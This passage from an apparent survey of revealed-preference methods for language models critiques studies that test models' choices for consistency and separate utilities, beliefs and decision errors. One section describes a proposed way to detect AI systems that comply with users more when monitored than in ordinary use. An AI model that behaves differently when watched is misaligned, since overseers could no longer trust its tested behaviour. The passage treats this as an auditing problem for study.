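The test is also easy to pass by luck. Someone who split the $10 at random in each round would satisfy GARP eight times out of nine. The test becomes harder when there are more rounds and goods, and when the budgets overlap in many places.

*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes using results like Afriat's to evaluate and train language models. These results are attractive because they are complete, meaning that if a model's purchases satisfy GARP, no further test of the same purchases can show that they conflict with utility maximisation. The test also needs no human labels, because the analyst can generate any number of budgets and check the answers against one another. Andrews stresses that a model with a terrible objective can still pass. He also suggests giving the model a fixed role for each batch of questions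 and checking consistency only within that role. If a model passed every such test, at least one utility function would fit its answers in each role, but there would not necessarily be one that fit its answers across all roles.

GARP either holds or fails, so analysts often report how badly a set of choices fails. Afriat's measure, the critical cost efficiency index, counts a basket as an available alternative only if it cost at most a fraction e of what the chooser spent. The index is the largest e at which the contradictions disappear. In the first example, each rejected basket cost 80% of the budget, so the index is 0.8. An index of 1 normally means that the choices satisfy GARP, but when costs tie exactly, the index can be 1 despite a violation.

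In 2023, Chen and colleagues ran this test on GPT-3.5, with budgets for risky assets, payments over time, gifts to others and food. The average index was above 0.997 in all four areas, higher than for people in comparable experiments. Andrews points out that these tests had only two goods and relatively few budgets, so a test with more of both might find more violations. He also cites Wen's 2025 finding that giving a model a professional role, such as economist or biotechnology expert, substantially reduces its compliance with GARP.

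### Moral questions with a budget

In *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, Seror (2025) used budget constraints to test the moral views of 39 models. Each model rated its agreement with five statements on a scale from 0 to 5. One statement was that it is acceptable to withhold the truth to spare someone's feelings, and another was that it is acceptable to use personal data without consent if society benefits. The models rated the statements freely in one round, then completed 160 rounds in which the five ratings had to satisfy a constraint. In one such round, twice the rating for the first statement plus the ratings for the other four had to equal 12, so a model that gave the first statement a 5 had only 2 points left for the others.

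Language models often make mistakes in arithmetic, so each of Seror's prompts listed 100 randomly drawn sets of ratings that already met the constraint, and the model picked one. The list might not include the set that a perfectly consistent model would most prefer, so even such a model could violate GARP. Seror therefore compared each model's efficiency index with those of 1,000 simulated choosers that picked at random from the same lists.

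Seven of the 39 models did better than at least 95% of their random counterparts, and two of those seven did better than 99%. If all 39 had chosen at random, we would expect about two to reach the 95% mark, so luck is unlikely to explain all seven. But 30 models were indistinguishable from random choosers even at the 90% mark. Several models picked "Option 1" throughout the constrained rounds, which amounts to choosing at random because the list order was random.

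Doing better than chance is much easier than fitting a utility function. A model that followed one moral outlook in half the rounds and another in the rest would probably beat a random chooser, although no single utility function described it. Seror acknowledges that the models do not satisfy GARP, so his title claims more than the test can establish. He also estimated the ratings each model would ideally give. For the seven that passed at the 95% mark, the estimates ran from 2.2 to 3.06, close to the neutral 2.5. These estimates are weak evidence of moderate views, because the constraints started equally from all corners of the scale and random choices would therefore also average near the middle.

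The models date from October 2024 or earlier, and each model answered each round only once. A model that has a utility function but answers with some randomness can violate GARP by chance. To distinguish chance violations from a lasting inconsistency, researchers have to repeat each question and compare averages or frequencies.

### Valuing one item and comparing two offers

In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models each question 15 times. The model reads a description of a user's preferences, then answers on that user's behalf. In one type of question, it estimates the most the user would pay for an item, such as a flight. In the other, it reads two offers, each an item with a price, and estimates how much the second price would have to rise or fall to make the user indifferent between them.

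The two types of answer should agree. Suppose the model judges that the user would pay up to $400 for flight A and up to $500 for flight B, and the airlines charge $300 for A and $350 for B. The user would then gain $100 from A and $150 from B, so B's price would have to rise by $50 to make the offers equally good. If the model is asked directly how much B's price would have to rise and its average answer is $20, the two types of answer disagree by $30.

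Comparisons between offers should also agree with one another. If M's price would have to rise by $30 to match A, and B's would have to rise by $40 to match M, then B's would have to rise by $70 to match A. Ford and colleagues test this too, by comparing each direct answer with the sum of the two answers that go through an intermediate offer.

Another test checks whether one set of dollar values fits all of a model's answers. It covers nine cases per model, with three user descriptions in each of three domains (flights, apartments and hotels). In each case, the test finds the dollar values for the items that best fit the model's average answers, then measures the typical error that remains. These values are unrestricted, so a poor fit can't be due to a wrong formula for how much a shorter flight or a bigger bedroom is worth. Five of the six models failed in all nine cases, and Qwen 3.6 27B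 failed in four.

| Model | Error, flights | Error, apartments | Error, hotels | Path test failures (of 96) | Item-value test failures (of 48) | Reversed preferences, item-value test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 66 | 41 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 51 | 37 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 37 | 40 | 1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 38 | 31 | 2 |
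| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 53 | 42 | 5 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 6 | 20 | 1 |

The errors are percentages of the average price of the offers. A failure means the two estimates differ by more than sampling error would likely explain (a 95% confidence interval for the difference excludes zero). Even a consistent model would therefore fail about one comparison in 20. A reversed preference means the item values clearly favour one offer while the direct comparison clearly favours the other.

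For flights, the best single set of values misses the average answers by about $8 to $18. That is enough to reject exact consistency, but it hardly matters to a user choosing between flights that differ in value by $100. For hotels, the misses are large, at about $104 to $247. Part of this difference comes from the design, because the fit for flights had up to 19 adjustable values to account for 38 average answers, while the fit for hotels had three to account for 23.

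Qwen has the largest error for hotels but the fewest failures. Noisier answers would explain both, because noise widens the confidence intervals and adds to the measured error. A low number of failures is therefore evidence of consistency only if the answers are also precise.

All these tests assume that utility is linear in money, so that a dollar is worth the same to the user whatever she has already spent. Suppose she can't afford more than $2,000 a month in rent. A model might correctly judge that she would pay at most $2,000 for a studio and at most $2,000 for a much nicer one-bedroom apartment. It might also correctly judge that, if both were priced at $1,500, the one-bedroom could cost $300 more before she was indifferent between them. The item values imply a difference of zero and the comparison implies $300, yet her preferences are coherent. A tight budget could even produce some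 of the reversals. Ford and colleagues say that their model excludes binding budgets and wealth effects. They reject a single utility measured in dollars, but not every possible utility function over items and money.

There is also no comparison with people, whose stated willingness to pay is known to depend on how researchers ask. And because the models were judging what a user would want, the failures are inconsistencies in their predictions. These would cause problems for software that uses such predictions to book a hotel, but we can't infer from them whether the models' own choices would fit one utility function.

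### Several consistent rankings

Inconsistent choices can come from a mixture of consistent rankings. In the Condorcet paradox, a language model that uses the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB equally often will pick A over B, B over C and C over A, each two-thirds of the time.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, argue that something like this happens in real models. They had seven open models compare every possible pair of 50 items in each of four tasks. Two tasks had right answers: which of two US cities has more people, and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. In the other two, the models chose which of two jokes was funnier, or which of two pedestrians a driverless car should sacrifice. The pedestrian dilemmas came from the Moral Machine, a large online experiment. Each pair appeared in both orders and with four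 versions of the instructions.

Chawla and colleagues first tested strong stochastic transitivity. Under this condition, if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, A should beat C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. In the Condorcet example, A should beat C at least two-thirds of the time but does so one-third of the time, a shortfall of 33 percentage points. They averaged the shortfalls over triples of items.

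Sampling error alone would produce some shortfalls, so they estimated what shortfalls to expect from a single noisy ranking. They scored each item by its average win rate, then fitted a curve that predicts how often one item beats another from the gap between their scores. The curve could take any shape that never fell as the gap widened. They simulated 1,000 datasets from this curve and compared the simulated shortfalls with the real ones. When they repeated this separately for each version of the instructions and each order, every model had significantly larger shortfalls than expected on every task. The typical excess ranged from 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations to 9.2 for OLMo 3 7B on the Moral Machine.

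### Whether one ranking can fail the test

Chawla and colleagues conclude from these results that no single ranking can explain the models' choices, however noisy they are. That conclusion is too strong because their test assumes that the noise has the same distribution for every item. They justify the test by stating that all random utility models, including Thurstone's, satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, but a Thurstonian model with unequal variances can violate that condition.

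Suppose the mean utilities of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, and their standard deviations are 0.1, 0.1 and 10. The Thurstonian formula then gives these rates:

| Pair | Gap in means | Combined standard deviation | Rate for the first option |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.14 | nearly 100% |
| B over C | 1 | 10.0 | 54% |
| A over C | 2 | 10.0 | 58% |

Strong stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C nearly 100% of the time. The actual rate is 58%, and this 42-point shortfall is larger than the one in the Condorcet example. Yet a single ranking of mean utilities matches the majority choice in every pair. The shortfall arises because the language model's answers are far more erratic whenever C is an option.

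The utilities in *Utility Engineering* come from a Thurstonian model with a separate variance for each outcome, so violations of strong stochastic transitivity are no evidence against that model. Unequal noise also seems a natural explanation for some of the cases Chawla and colleagues describe. In DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers about city populations, 13.8% of the triples containing Denver violated strong stochastic transitivity, compared with an average of 5.7%. The mixture model puts Denver third in two of its rankings and 41st in the most common one. A simpler possibility is that DeepSeek has one ranking of the other cities and is very unsure where Denver belongs.

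A cycle of majorities would be harder to explain away. In a Thurstonian model, the item with the higher mean wins more than half the time whatever the variances are, so majorities can't form a cycle, even if the noise is correlated between items. (Independent noise with a lopsided distribution can produce cycles, as in sets of dice where each die usually beats the next and the last usually beats the first.) Chawla and colleagues give one example from GPT-OSS 20B. It usually sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. Fifty people form 19,600 triples, however, so a single cycle is weak evidence. We would need to know whether there are more cycles than a Thurstonian model with unequal variances would produce by chance. Chawla and colleagues tabulate controlled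 results for shortfalls and for a related quantity based on products of the rates, but not for the number of cycles.

Labels could also cause cycles. In the algorithm that Chawla and colleagues give, the software draws two random letters once for each pair of items, so each item in the pair keeps its letter in both orders and all four versions of the instructions. Suppose a Bradley–Terry model places item A 0.2 above item B and B 0.2 above item C, but when A is compared with C, the letter assigned to C adds 0.5 to the log-odds of choosing C. Then A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 55% of the time, and C beats A 52% of the time. Drawing new letters for every question would remove this cycle, but controlling for order and wording would not.

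### What the mixture model adds

Chawla and colleagues next fitted a model with up to five rankings. For each answer, the model first draws one component, choosing component k with probability π(k). With probability α(k) it then flips a coin between the two items, and otherwise it follows a Bradley–Terry model with that component's own utilities. The chance of choosing item i over item j is therefore

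P(i over j) = Σ π(k) × [ α(k)/2 + (1 − α(k)) / (1 + exp(−(u(i,k) − u(j,k)))) ]

where the sum runs over the components. The coin flips are there because models sometimes decline to judge and announce that they are picking at random.

Chawla and colleagues use the weights to compute the effective number of rankings a model uses. Two equally common rankings count as 2, while a 90–10 split counts as about 1.4 because the second ranking is rare. The effective number varies widely between models. It is 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B on the Moral Machine and for OLMo 3 7B on city populations, but exactly 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B on both. Chawla and colleagues also fitted the mixture model to human answers on the Moral Machine, where a mixture is plausible because the data pool answers from many people. The largest component, with 59% of the weight, favors sparing children and pregnant women. Another, with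 26%, favors sparing doctors, executives and other high-status people who obey the law. Gemma 4's single ranking resembles the larger of these two human components (a rank correlation of 0.68), but the components for its predecessor, Gemma 3 12B, resemble neither and are hard to interpret.

A mixture of rankings can't explain all the violations of strong stochastic transitivity that the paper reports. In eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the choices violate it even though the fitted mixture consists of a single ranking. OLMo on half-lives is one of these eight, and its excess shortfall of 7.7 points is the fifth largest in the study. Unequal noise is an obvious candidate for explaining the violations in these cases.

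Better evidence for several rankings comes from predicting pairs left out of the fitting. Chawla and colleagues divided the pairs into five groups, left out each group in turn, and fitted the models to the rest. In most cases, the mixture predicted the missing win rates at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry scale, with or without coin flips. The improvement was largest for half-lives and the Moral Machine. Random letters could not produce this improvement, because a letter that favours one item in one pair doesn't help predict another pair. But a single ranking with unequal variances might produce it, because an item that gets erratic answers in some pairs will probably get them in others. They did not test such a model. It would be a natural alternative to the mixture because it has fewer free parameters: 98 for 50 items, compared with 254 for a mixture with five components.

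On jokes and city populations, the improvement was small or absent. Chawla and colleagues attribute this to fits that contain little more than one ranking, but their own estimates include four models with an effective number between 2 and 5 on populations and five with more than 1.6 on jokes. A component that doesn't improve predictions may be fitting noise.

The method also cannot always recover the components reliably, because the data record only how often each item beats each other item, not which answers came from the same ranking. As with mixtures in general, very different components can then produce similar win rates, so the fit depends on the assumed Bradley–Terry curve and on prior assumptions about the utilities. Four of the 28 fits did not converge properly, including Qwen 2.5 14B on the Moral Machine. In simulations with known components, recovery was good for small numbers of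 components, worse for five, particularly when they were similar, and failed when most answers were coin flips. The paper claims faithful recovery for up to four components, but the main set of simulations it describes used one, two, three and five. The estimates of 4.9 for DeepSeek and OLMo are close to the maximum the model allows, where recovery is least reliable.

Chawla and colleagues accept that the components have no independent validation, and suggest looking for matching themes in the models' reasoning. If the models discussed vulnerability when giving the answers in the component that spares children, and social status when giving the others, the case for separate rankings would be much stronger. For now, a second ranking on moral questions isn't necessarily a second set of values, because several models' answers about city sizes also took more than one ranking to describe, and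 on a factual question a second ranking can only be a mistake.

### A mixture of the user's utility and the model's

When an AI system chooses on someone's behalf, the two parts of a mixture might be the user's preferences and the system's own. Suleymanov (2026), in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, asks whether choice data could separate them. In his Luce Alignment Model, the system follows the user with probability α and itself otherwise, and each follows the Luce model:

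P(x) = α × u(x)/Σu + (1 − α) × v(x)/Σv

The sums run over the options on the menu, and u and v are positive Luce weights. Suleymanov calls α "compliance" and the similarity of u and v "alignment". A system can have high compliance and low alignment. If it nearly always defers to the user, it may choose almost exactly as she would even though its preferences are very different.

Suppose the user's weights for three options are (4, 1, 1), the system's are (1, 4, 1), and α is one half. From a menu of the first and third options, the user would pick the first 80% of the time and the system 50%, which averages to 65%. The odds of the first over the third are therefore 65 to 35, or 1.86. From the full menu, the first option gets 41.7% of the choices and the third gets 16.7%, so the odds rise to 2.5. They rise because the second option attracts most of the runs in which the system follows its own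 weights. The runs that end in the first or third option are then mostly ones that follow the weights of the user, who strongly prefers the first.

A mixture can violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) even though each of its parts satisfies it. Suleymanov proves that in his model the combined choices satisfy IIA only if α is 0 or 1, or u and v are proportional.

If the analyst also knows how the user would choose, she can use the violation to find α. She tries a value, subtracts that share of the user's choices, and checks whether the remainder satisfies IIA, as the system's own choices should. With α at 0.3, the remaining odds of the first option over the third are 1.41 in the pair and 1.86 in the triple, so 0.3 is wrong. At 0.5 they are 1 in both. There is no need to search, because Suleymanov gives a formula. For two menus S and T that both contain x and y, and two sets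 of choice probabilities p and q, let

G(p, q) = p(x from S) × q(y from T) − p(y from S) × q(x from T)

Then, writing a for the AI system's observed choices and h for the user's,

α = G(a, a) / (G(a, h) + G(h, a))

In the example this is 0.0375/0.075, which is 0.5. Once the analyst knows α, the remainder gives v, up to an arbitrary scale.

The formula fails when the system chooses exactly as the user does, because both terms are then zero. Either the system has the same preferences as the user, or it has different ones and always defers. An auditor would want to know which, because a small drop in compliance could do harm if the preferences are opposed but not if they are the same.

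Without the user's choices, the analyst faces a further problem. Exchanging u and v and replacing α with 1 − α leaves the formula for P(x) unchanged, because it only changes the order in which we add the two terms. No amount of data on the system's choices can undo this. What Suleymanov shows is that, with at least four options and violations of IIA, the data nearly always determine everything except which utility belongs to whom. (The three-option example is too small for this theorem. Equal weights are also an awkward case, because α can't then help to match up the recovered values.)

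His proof is a procedure, which he demonstrates on four options with u = (1, 2, 4, 5), v = (1, 0.8, 0.4, 0.2) and α = 0.75. The first option has a weight of 1 by convention. For each of the others, the choice probabilities lead to a cubic equation whose solutions include that option's weights under u and v. For the second option the solutions are 2, 0.8 and about 1.34, one of which must be spurious. Pairing 2 with 0.8 implies that α is 0.75 or 0.25, while pairing 2 with 1.34 implies 0.41 or 0.59. The third option also allows 0.75 or 0.25, but not 0.41 or 0.59. Since α must be the same for every option, 1.34 is spurious. This requirement also shows which weights belong to the same utility function.

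The analyst knows that one utility function governs three-quarters of the choices and that another, which ranks the options in the opposite order, governs the rest. But she doesn't know whether the system follows the user 75% of the time or 25%. Assuming that α is above one half would settle this, but it would also assume most of what she wants to find out. It would be better to have one reliable fact about the user, such as a preference for the fourth option over the first.

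Suleymanov does not apply the mathematical model to any real system, and a language model differs considerably from what it describes. There may be more than two components, and the second need not be the system's own preferences. It could equally be a misreading of the user's instructions in some runs. In Buchanan and Foster's experiments, adding an inferior portfolio changed the odds between the other two, although there was no separate user whose preferences could conflict with the language model's. An analyst who applied the formula to these violations would still get a value for α. If she has the user's choices, she can at least check the mathematical model, because every pair of menus that violates IIA must give the same α if it is correct.

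Suleymanov also suggests comparing compliance in monitored tests with compliance in ordinary use, to detect systems that behave better when observed. Suppose α is 0.9 in the laboratory, where the user's choices are known. If the data from ordinary use fit either 0.6 or 0.4, compliance has fallen in both cases. If they fit either 0.9 or 0.1, they don't show whether the system is behaving as it did in the laboratory or has almost stopped following the user.

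## Separating utility from beliefs and decision errors

An AI system that acts on a user's behalf has to predict the result of each action and judge which result is best. A strange choice may therefore come from strange values, a mistaken belief about the consequences, or a failure to work out which action is best. *Utility Engineering* mostly avoids this problem by presenting outcomes as facts, but the problem returns when the options are actions with uncertain results.

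Suppose a language model is indifferent between a sure gain worth 5 units of utility and a bet that pays a prize if a patient has heart disease. The model may believe that the probability of heart disease is 0.5 and value the prize at 10, or believe that the probability is 0.25 and value the prize at 20. The bet has an expected utility of 5 in both cases, so we can't tell which is true by comparing the bet with more sure gains.

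An analyst can separate utility from beliefs by varying the event while keeping the prize the same. If the model is indifferent between winning the prize when the patient has heart disease and winning it when a fair coin lands heads, it assigns heart disease a probability of 0.5, provided that the prize has the same utility whether or not the patient is ill. Even this method of measuring beliefs therefore needs an assumption about utility, and that assumption is unlikely to hold if the prize is a supply of heart medicine.

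### Recovering beliefs, utilities and sensitivity together

Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, examines how much of this an analyst can recover from choices alone. In his model, each option leads to one of several consequences. The worst consequence has a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. The chooser's beliefs about what each option will lead to depend on the option's features, through a set of unknown weights. The probability of choosing option r is then

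P(r) = exp(α × EU(r)) / Σ exp(α × EU(j))

where EU(r) is the expected utility of option r, the sum runs over the menu, and α is the chooser's sensitivity to expected utility. At α = 0 it chooses at random, and as α grows it picks the best option more and more reliably.

Helzner proves that α is identified if we know the expected utilities and they differ on at least one menu. If we don't know them, choices identify only the product of α and the gaps between them. This is the earlier problem of separating utility from temperature. Fixing the utilities of the best and worst consequences doesn't fully solve it here, because the gaps also depend on beliefs. If a chooser thinks two options have similar chances of success, the gap between their expected utilities will be small, however much she cares about success.

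In simulations, Helzner nevertheless recovered α fairly well. His 90% intervals contained the true value in 45 of 50 trials, although they were wide when α was large. The intervals for beliefs and utilities were wide throughout, because a change in one could largely compensate for a change in the other. The good results for α depend on the options he simulated and on the prior distributions he assumed, which limit how large or small the expected-utility gaps can plausibly be.

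Whether more data can identify the beliefs depends on how many belief weights are unknown and how many independent differences in expected utility the choices supply. With 15 options, five features and three consequences, there are 10 free belief weights and up to 14 differences. Helzner checked 20 sets of weights numerically and found that, with the utilities and α known, any small change to the weights would alter at least one difference. The weights are therefore identified at least locally, and his poor estimates of them reflect too few choices. His experiments on real language models used 30 options and 32 features, which gives 64 or 96 unknown weights, depending on the task, but only 29 differences. The beliefs would therefore remain unidentified even with unlimited answers.

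Lotteries with stated probabilities should help identify the utilities, because choices between them don't depend on beliefs. Helzner proves that a sufficiently varied set of lotteries identifies both the utilities and α. He then ran 100 simulations comparing 50 choices under uncertainty with a mix of 25 such choices and 25 choices between lotteries. The mix narrowed the intervals for the utilities by only 0.8% and did not detectably reduce the error in the estimates of the utilities or α. Increasing the number of choices under uncertainty from 25 to 50 had reduced the error in α by 27%.

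These samples are small by the standards of research on language models, and Helzner did not select the lotteries to be informative. A researcher with thousands of well-chosen lotteries could do much better, but she would have to show this with her own simulation, since the identification proof doesn't establish how many answers she needs. She should also check how wide the intervals are. Helzner's intervals for beliefs and utilities passed a standard calibration test, meaning that they contained the true values about as often as they should, but very wide intervals can also pass this test.

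He also applied the method to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two models from 2024. Each made 300 choices at each of five temperatures in two tasks: deciding which insurance claims to investigate, and choosing between gambles on urns. GPT-4o's estimated sensitivity α fell as the temperature rose, from about 110 to 52 in the urn task, as we would expect if α measures how reliably a model acts on its expected utilities. Claude's estimates showed no clear trend. But the insurance experiment could reliably detect a decline in Claude's α only if the decline was steeper than GPT-4o's, so the results aren't evidence that the models differ.

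Even the result for GPT-4o has more than one explanation. Before choosing, the model wrote an assessment of each option at the same temperature it used for the choice, and Helzner derived the features from these assessments. A higher temperature could have made the assessments worse, the choices more erratic, or both. In the urn task, some urns have unknown contents, and a model that avoids them may dislike unknown odds, expect the worst, or choose carelessly. Helzner's formula has no term for a dislike of unknown odds, so that dislike would appear as pessimistic beliefs or low sensitivity.

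### Asking for the beliefs separately

If choices alone don't reveal a model's beliefs, researchers can ask for them. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, did this for four medical problems: structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in infants. They gave each model a description of a patient and asked for the probability that the patient had the condition. In a separate prompt, they asked it to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. They then fitted the penalties for a false positive, a false negative and a deferral that best explained the decisions, given the reported probabilities.

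Suppose a false positive has a loss of 1, a false negative 4 and a deferral 0.5. If the condition has probability p, diagnosing it has an expected loss of 1 − p and ruling it out 4p. The policy that minimizes expected loss is to rule the condition out when p is below 12.5%, diagnose it when p is above 50%, and defer in between. An analyst who observes those two thresholds can calculate the ratios between the losses. The overall scale stays unidentified, as in any logit model, so Yamin and colleagues report only ratios. But the thresholds are probabilities, so the analyst can locate them only if she knows the probability the model assigned to the condition for each patient.

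The table shows the percentage of decisions that match the action with the lowest expected cost, given the relevant probabilities. The first column uses the costs that the model proposed, and the others use fitted costs.

| Model | Model's proposed costs | Fitted costs, basic prompt | Fitted costs, own estimate in the prompt | Fitted costs, reference probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
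| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% | 89.8% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% | 99.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% | 90.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% | 98.8% |

The fitted costs describe the decisions much better than the proposed costs do. Yamin and colleagues take this as evidence that models can't accurately report the objectives behind their decisions. That conclusion doesn't quite follow, because they asked the models what the relative costs should be, in one case for designing a clinical decision support system. A doctor could answer that question sensibly and still make decisions that reflect different costs.

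The fitted costs also need careful interpretation. A model that deferred on every patient would score 100% with a deferral cost of zero, whatever it believed, and several models almost always deferred under the basic prompt. The prompt may encourage this because it asks whether the model can make a decision and treats "No" as a deferral. A model might answer "No" because the evidence is thin, without weighing the cost of further tests. Comparing each score with the share of the model's most common action would show how much the beliefs and costs improve on always predicting that action.

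### Whether the reported beliefs guide the choices

A reported probability is useful here only if it is the one the model acts on. Yamin and colleagues tested this by predicting each decision from the reported probability, then adding whether the patient really had the condition. If the reported probability captures everything the model inferred about the patient, adding the true condition shouldn't improve the prediction. They asked for the probability both with and without stating the penalties for errors. For three of the four models, stating the penalties made the reported probabilities do worse on this test, so the main analysis uses the question that leaves them out.

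Stating the costs also changed the models' probability estimates. The typical change was between 0.11 and 0.22, compared with 0.09 to 0.11 when the researchers repeated the question without costs. A patient's chance of having diabetes doesn't depend on the cost of a misdiagnosis, so the larger changes suggest that the stakes affected some models' estimates. The effect was largest in Llama and DeepSeek.

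To see whether errors in the reported beliefs matter, Yamin and colleagues added random noise to them and fitted the costs again. Noise that changed the probabilities by about 10% on average changed the cost ratios by no more than about 2.5% under the basic prompt. Averaging five reports for each patient made a difference of less than 2%. These checks address random errors, which largely cancel across patients, but not a consistent gap between the probabilities a model reports and those it acts on.

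A model might consider a missed illness and a false alarm equally bad but act as if the odds of illness were twice what it reports. It would then start diagnosing illness at a reported probability of one in three, because it would treat those odds of 1 to 2 as even. An analyst who trusts the reports would conclude that the model considers a missed illness twice as bad as a false alarm. Observing its choices for more patients would only make her more confident in this mistaken conclusion.

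In one experiment, Yamin and colleagues put a model's own probability estimate into the prompt before asking for the decision. The models then deferred less and the fitted cost ratios changed substantially, though little should have changed if the models had already been acting on those estimates. Supplying a more accurate probability had a similar effect. The researchers had used the original fitted costs to predict how much the more accurate probabilities would reduce losses, but these predictions correlated slightly negatively with the actual reductions (−0.26).

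They conclude that including a probability in the prompt changes a model's effective preferences. When they used costs fitted to the new decisions, the correlation rose to 0.75, although this is a weaker test because it predicts the results of the same decisions the costs were fitted to. Another explanation is that the model had not been acting on its reported probabilities, so the original costs were wrong. A number in the prompt may also make "Yes" a more natural reply when the model is asked whether it can decide. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because the evidence for a change in preferences depends on the reported beliefs being the ones the model acted on.

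The results are better when the prompt states a cost function. Replacing the original fitted costs with the stated ones, while keeping the reported beliefs, gave predictions that correlated at 0.56 with the actual reductions in loss. The reported beliefs and fitted costs therefore carry some information about how the models decide. But the models didn't reliably adopt the stated costs. Even with high reasoning, GPT-5's fitted ratios moved in the wrong direction in 12.5% of settings.

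### Choices that depend on other players

In a game, the best action also depends on what the other players will do. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, deal with this by telling the model exactly what rule its partner follows. They assume the model believes this description, then estimate the model's preferences and decision errors together.

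They used three games, each lasting one to five rounds. In the public goods game, players contribute to a common fund that benefits both. In the collective-risk dilemma, they may lose money if their contributions fall below a threshold, and in the common-pool resource dilemma they draw on a shared stock that can run out. Each choice also has a stated effect on the environment. The assumed utility function is

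U = m × [(1 − a) × own payoff + a × partner's payoff] − q × payoff gap + e × environmental outcome

The weights m, q and e measure concern for money, equality and the environment, and their sizes add to 1. The number a is the share of the monetary weight that goes to the partner. Abels and colleagues add five parameters for how the model decides: how reliably it picks better actions, how much it discounts later rounds, how often it looks only one round ahead, how strongly it tends to repeat its last action, and how often it picks at random.

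Different combinations of these parameters can produce the same choices. Suppose that each token contributed to the public fund returns 0.6 tokens to each player, and that the partner always copies the model's previous contribution. Contributing a token then costs the model 0.4 tokens now and brings it 0.6 in the next round. A selfish model that plans ahead will contribute. So will a model that considers only the current round, if it gives the partner more than 40% of its monetary weight. Their choices differ in the last round, when the selfish model stops contributing because there is no later round in which the partner could copy it.

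Abels and colleagues ran Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B through 500 scenarios per game, repeating 100 of them ten times. They also gave the models fifteen one-off tasks from economics and psychology, such as dividing money between themselves and someone else. All three models valued their partner's money about as much as their own in these tasks, but gave it almost no weight in the games. Difficulty in planning ahead can't fully explain this difference, because the models also earned more in the last round, when there were no later rounds to plan for, than their answers to the one-off tasks predicted.

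As a rough check on the estimates, the researchers gave the models 24 descriptions of what to value, 23 of which correspond to definite weights. The estimates correlated strongly with the intended weights (0.87 to 0.92 in the three games), but small differences between weights were harder to recover. The average estimated weight on money was 0.47 for models told to give it a third of the total weight and 0.48 for models told to give it half. For models told to care only about the environment, the average estimated environmental weight was 0.99 in the collective-risk dilemma but only 0.42 in the common-pool game.

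Such gaps could arise because the model didn't follow its instructions, its choices were uninformative, or the assumed utility function was wrong. Choices in the common-pool game were probably uninformative, because taking less from the stock can protect both the environment and the model's own earnings. The intended weights also aren't strictly a true answer, because the models saw only a verbal description of them, and nobody knows what weights a model would have to use to follow that description correctly.

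Estimating preferences and errors together predicted new scenarios better than fixing the preferences at their intended values and estimating only the errors. Parameters estimated from one game usually predicted the chosen action in another at least as well as assuming perfect play with the intended preferences. These results show that the estimates are useful for prediction, but Abels and colleagues acknowledge that they don't establish a unique separation between preferences and decision-making. When a mistake and a preference predict the same choices, the estimates depend partly on the prior assumptions, which favour accurate, far-sighted play.

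### Inferring rewards from behaviour

The games are an example of a wider problem. In reinforcement learning, a developer specifies a reward for each step, and an algorithm looks for a policy (a rule for choosing an action in every situation) that maximizes total reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with a policy and looks for a reward function that would explain it. The utility functions in earlier sections correspond to the case with only one step.

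Even if we know that the policy is the best possible one, many reward functions will explain it. A reward of zero everywhere always works, because every policy is then equally good. Assuming that the chooser picks better actions more often, as the softmax formula does, rules out this trivial answer but leaves others. One of them is potential shaping, which adds an amount to each step that depends on how "promising" the situations before and after it are:

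R′(s, s′) = R(s, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here R(s, s′) is the original reward for moving from situation s to situation s′, γ is the discount applied to each later step, and Φ can be any function of the situation. When we add up the discounted rewards along a path, the Φ of each intermediate situation appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If Φ is zero at the end, each path's total changes only by −Φ of the starting situation. That change is the same for all paths from that start, so the best policy doesn't change.

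Suppose an AI agent doesn't discount future rewards, and one reward function gives it 1 for sending a correct report. Another gives it 5 for checking the draft, then −4 for sending a correct report after a check. Both total 1 and lead to the same behaviour, but someone who read the second as a list of values would conclude that the agent likes checking and dislikes sending reports.

Rewards can also be ambiguous when an action has uncertain results. Suppose an action succeeds half the time. Rewards of 10 for success and 0 for failure have the same average as a reward of 5 for either result, so they explain the same behaviour. If a better tool later makes success certain, the action is worth 10 under the first reward function but still 5 under the second. The agent's choice might then depend on which one is correct.

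Joar Skalse and colleagues analysed such ambiguities in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2023). They consider an ambiguity harmless for a particular use if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same answer for that use. Potential shaping is harmless for finding the best policy, even in an environment that works differently. Moving reward between possible results is harmless only if their probabilities stay the same. Neither is harmless if we want to know what the agent values at each step.

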